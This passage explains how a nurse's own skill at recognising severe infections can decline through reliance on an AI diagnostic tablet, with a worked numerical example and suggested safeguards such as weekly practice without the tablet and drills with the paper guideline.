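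Some loss of skill can be acceptable if the tablet is nearly always available. Suppose the nurse recognises 80 of 100 severe infections before she starts using the tablet and 86 with it. After a year, she recognises only 70 when it is switched off. She would still find more infections overall than before, as long as the tablet was unavailable for fewer than 37.5 percent of patients. But on days when it failed, she would miss 10 more infections in every 100 than she did before she started using it.

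Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. One morning a week, the nurse could record her decision for each child before the tablet shows its colour. This would keep her in practice while the children still benefited from the tablet, and the clinic could see whether her own judgments were getting worse. The clinic could also run an occasional drill with the paper guideline, so that she remembers how to use it when the tablet's battery runs out.
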